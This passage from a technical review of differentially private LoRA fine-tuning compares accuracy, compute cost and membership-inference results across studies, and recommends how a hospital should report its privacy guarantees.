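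Hu and colleagues show that, for a single step, the two procedures add noise of about the same size at a given epsilon. The theorem therefore seems to account for a saving that private LoRA already gets by adding noise to a smaller matrix. This result doesn't justify a hospital claiming a lower epsilon than its software calculates for private LoRA.

The researchers tested the procedure on image classification. They took a pre-trained ResNet-50, which turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, and trained only a final layer to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes. At small epsilons, their procedure was more accurate than training the whole layer with DP-SGD. Frozen-A LoRA was also more accurate than DP-SGD, but only at even smaller epsilons. At large epsilons, which require little noise, DP-SGD did as well or slightly better because it had no low-rank restriction.

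This test favours the low-rank methods. The researchers tried 600 combinations of settings for each of them but only 20 for DP-SGD, whose learning rate came from earlier work. The delta of 0.0001 was also five times 1/n, where n is the number of training pictures, although the usual advice is to keep delta below 1/n. A ten-class output layer is also far simpler than a language model with dozens of adapted matrices.

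In a separate experiment, they attacked small image classifiers trained with this kind of noisy projection. With a noise level of 0.5, the attack's AUC rose from 0.56 at rank 16 to 0.86 at rank 512. The classifiers' accuracy also rose, from 33% to 51%, so the low-rank classifiers were protected partly because they had learned less.

### How much accuracy DP costs

*Efficient and Private* (Ma, Passerat-Palmbach and Usynin, 2024) is one of the earlier comparisons of fine-tuning methods under DP. The researchers tuned DistilBERT, a small language model with 67 million weights, to tell whether film reviews were positive. LoRA at rank 8 trained about 740,000 weights. They also tested small bottleneck networks and (IA)³, a method that multiplies some of the model's internal values by learned factors. The table gives accuracy at a delta of 0.00001.

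| Method | No DP | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.3% | 84.9% | 84.3% | 83.6% |
| LoRA | 90.7% | 85.9% | 85.3% | 84.7% |
| Bottleneck networks | 87.6% | 75.6% | 74.8% | 73.8% |
| (IA)³ | 90.1% | – | – | – |

(IA)³ has no private results because the software couldn't compute its gradient for each record separately.

LoRA was one point better than full fine-tuning at every epsilon, which is a small difference for so much less noise. On a harder task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, the two were almost equal at an epsilon of 4 (76.0% for LoRA and 76.4% for full fine-tuning). LoRA scored about 9 points lower there than it did with ordinary training. In the GPT-2 experiments of Du and colleagues, full fine-tuning had the best overall balance of privacy and usefulness under DP, and LoRA preserved usefulness best among the methods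 that train fewer parameters. So the evidence doesn't show that LoRA reliably makes private models more accurate.

LoRA's advantage in computing time and memory is much clearer. On the film reviews, DP raised the time for one pass through the data from 753 to 1,667 seconds with full fine-tuning, but only from 652 to 698 seconds with LoRA. Private LoRA needed 6.1 gigabytes of memory, compared with 8.5 for private full fine-tuning. But Ran and colleagues found that DP made LoRA 7 to 31 times slower, so the slowdown depends heavily on the model and the software.

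Dadsetan and Rudzicz tested private LoRA on two sizes of RoBERTa, another model for classifying text, at an epsilon of 6.7. After 400 steps, the larger model reached 94.2% on judging sentiment and 88.8% on matching questions and answers. The smaller one reached 91.8% and 80.7%. Dadsetan and Rudzicz argue that the noise slows training and may also make the final model worse. In one comparison on the sentiment task, the smaller model reached a similar validation loss with and without noise, but took longer with noise.

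Their remedy is to clean the noisy gradient before using it. A gradient matrix normally has a few strong directions and many weak ones, while random noise strengthens all of them. The developer knows exactly how much noise DP-SGD added, and can use random matrix theory to predict how much it has inflated each direction. The method shrinks the directions accordingly, discards those that look like pure noise, and restores the gradient's original length. Because these steps are all post-processing of the noisy gradient, they don't weaken the privacy guarantee.

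For the smaller RoBERTa on questions and answers, cleaning raised accuracy after 200 steps from 50.3%, about the same as guessing, to 78.2%. By step 400, the gap had narrowed, with accuracy at 80.7% without cleaning and 84.4% with it. Faster training can also improve privacy, because stopping earlier results in a lower epsilon.

The team also trained newer Qwen and Llama models to write text from tables of facts. After 50 steps, cleaning raised the BLEU score of a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights from 23 to 37 out of 100 on one of the two datasets, but raised that of a 4-billion-weight model only from 40.0 to 40.9. The runs were planned for 400 steps at an epsilon of 5.4, so these early results show faster learning rather than final quality. The team ran no privacy attacks.

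Larger base models may recover some of the lost accuracy. On the four sets of mathematics problems, Wang and Zhang reached an average of 59% with Gemma 3 4B and 70% with Gemma 3 12B, both at an epsilon of 6. But *DP-SelFT* (Wu, 2026) describes the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as substantial, even with LoRA.

### What attacks find after private training

In Ma and colleagues' tests on the film reviews without DP, a simple loss attack had an AUC of 0.59 against full fine-tuning and 0.52 against LoRA. With DP at an epsilon of 8, the AUC fell to 0.50 for full fine-tuning and fell by less for LoRA. The researchers suggest that DP may protect methods like LoRA less effectively because the noise affects only a few weights. A simpler explanation is that LoRA's AUC was already close to 0.50, the level of random guessing. The formal guarantee at a given epsilon is the same for both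 methods.

Du and colleagues started from models that leaked far more. They planted the sentence "The secret code is hzdh0831" in a set of Wikipedia articles, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on those articles, and ranked the code against 1,000 alternatives that the model had generated. Without DP, both full fine-tuning and rank-8 LoRA reached the maximum exposure. This contradicts earlier studies, which found the lowest exposure with LoRA.

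Repetition probably explains much of the conflict. The planted sentences made up 0.25% of the training set, or about 92 copies, whereas Das and colleagues planted their canary ten times. A model may easily memorise a secret that appears 92 times, whichever method is used to train it. Once both methods reach the maximum score, the test can't show which one leads to memorisation more readily.

With DP, exposure fell sharply for both methods, even at an epsilon of 50. That epsilon applies to one record. For 92 copies of a record it becomes 4,600, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee, but the noise and clipping still disrupted memorisation.

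They also ran the SPV-MIA membership attack on GPT-2 XL models tuned on news articles. Without DP, its AUC was 0.978 against full fine-tuning and above 0.80 against LoRA. With DP, it fell to about 0.58 for every method, and lowering epsilon further made little difference. The training articles and the outside articles came from separate parts of the dataset, so slight differences between the two parts may account for some of the remaining 0.08 above random guessing.

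*Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested LoRA with DP on models that write by filling in hidden tokens over several rounds instead of working from left to right. An attack had an AUC of 0.850 without DP, 0.548 at an epsilon of 10 and 0.512 at an epsilon of 1. The LoRA rank was 1,024, far higher than usual, so DP protected even a very large adapter against this attack.

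### Is a large epsilon good enough?

On its own, an epsilon of 8 gives almost no formal protection against membership inference, yet attacks on models with epsilons this large often do little better than chance. In an extreme example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier had an epsilon of about 136, and an attacker who knew all the other records had an AUC of only 0.62 at rank 32. That classifier had also learned much less than the same model trained without noise, with an accuracy of 36% instead of 62%.

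Part of the explanation is that the usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who can see the noisy gradient from every step, but someone who downloads an adapter sees only the final result of thousands of steps.

A better-informed attacker can still learn a good deal about the training data from a LoRA model trained with differential privacy. Marek and colleagues attacked such models using a shadow model tuned on similar data. The table gives the attack's AUC.

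| Training data | No DP | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat conversations | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| German Wikipedia | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Books | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Computer code | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Enron emails | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

At an epsilon of 8, an attacker with only the base model scored between 0.51 and 0.55 on the same datasets. So this much DP nearly stopped the weaker attacker but not the one with similar data. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) also found that LoRA's training records became easier to identify as epsilon rose from 0.5 to 5.

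Marek and colleagues conclude that effective protection needs an epsilon below 0.1, but some of their own figures make that threshold doubtful. If the training and outside records come from the same source, an epsilon of 0.1 limits the AUC to

$$\frac{e^{0.1}}{1+e^{0.1}} \approx 0.525$$

ignoring delta. The German Wikipedia figure is well above this limit, and some of the figures for full fine-tuning reach 0.80. Something other than memorisation must have helped the attack, or the private training contained a mistake. The team also reports the best result from several attack settings, which pushes the scores up. On the other four datasets, LoRA's AUC at an epsilon of 0.1 was within the limit, so the higher scores at an epsilon of 8 probably do reflect real leakage.

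LoRA also leaked less than full fine-tuning in these private models. On computer code, when both models had a perplexity of 4.8, the attack's AUC was 0.60 for LoRA and 0.83 for full fine-tuning. Developers who can only use a large epsilon therefore have some reason to combine differential privacy with LoRA.

Most of the accuracy loss comes from introducing DP at all, which weakens the case for settling for a large epsilon. In the film-review experiment, LoRA lost 4.8 points between no DP and an epsilon of 8, but only another 1.2 points between 8 and 1. Ordinary LoRA on Gemma lost 11 points between no DP and an epsilon of 6, then less than one more between 6 and 3. In the diffusion model, lowering epsilon from 10 to 1 raised perplexity only from 12.74 to 13.18.

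A hospital that has plenty of notes and has already accepted the drawbacks of DP should therefore try an epsilon of about 1, which limits any attacker to identifying 2.7% of training records at a 1% false positive rate. If the hospital has only a few thousand notes, or wants to protect whole patients instead of single records, the extra noise may ruin the model. In that case, a larger epsilon is still much better than LoRA alone, but the hospital should test the model with the strongest attacks available and not present epsilon to patients as a promise.

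### What a developer should report

An epsilon is hard to interpret without the details behind it. *Leaky Students* (2026) reports these details fairly well for its tests of private LoRA on Qwen3-1.7B. It gives an epsilon of 8, a delta of one divided by the number of training records, the clipping limits, the accounting method and the noise multipliers for two of its three tasks (0.698 and 0.60). Other researchers can use these details to check the calculation.

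That delta is still rather large, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy it, even with an epsilon of zero. A hospital with 100,000 notes should aim for a delta well below 0.00001.

The developer should state the unit of protection, whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding, removing or replacing one unit, and how the training program sampled batches. The usual privacy calculation assumes that each record enters each batch independently at random, which isn't true if the program shuffles the data and works through it in order.

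The report should list everything that leaves the hospital. If the training was differentially private, the guarantee covers the adapter, the merged model, its outputs and any synthetic text it generates. It doesn't cover an earlier version trained without noise, test scores calculated directly from patients' notes, or text used in pre-training.

Privacy accounting has to include tuning runs, which are easy to overlook. A hospital might train ten private models with different learning rates, each with an epsilon of 1, and release only the best. The choice depends on the patients' notes, so the other nine runs count even if nobody outside sees them. Under simple composition, the total epsilon is 10. Trying 600 combinations, as in the ResNet-50 experiment, would raise it to 600.

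The hospital can avoid most of this privacy loss by choosing its settings on public medical text. It can also generate synthetic notes with DP and choose the settings on those. Wu uses this second approach to decide which parts of a model to train, and the synthetic data adds to the privacy loss only once, when it is generated.

A complete statement of a privacy guarantee can still be short. For example, a hospital could say that its guarantee has an epsilon of 2 and a delta of one in a million for adding or removing all of one patient's notes, and covers the published adapter, the final training run and all twelve tuning runs.
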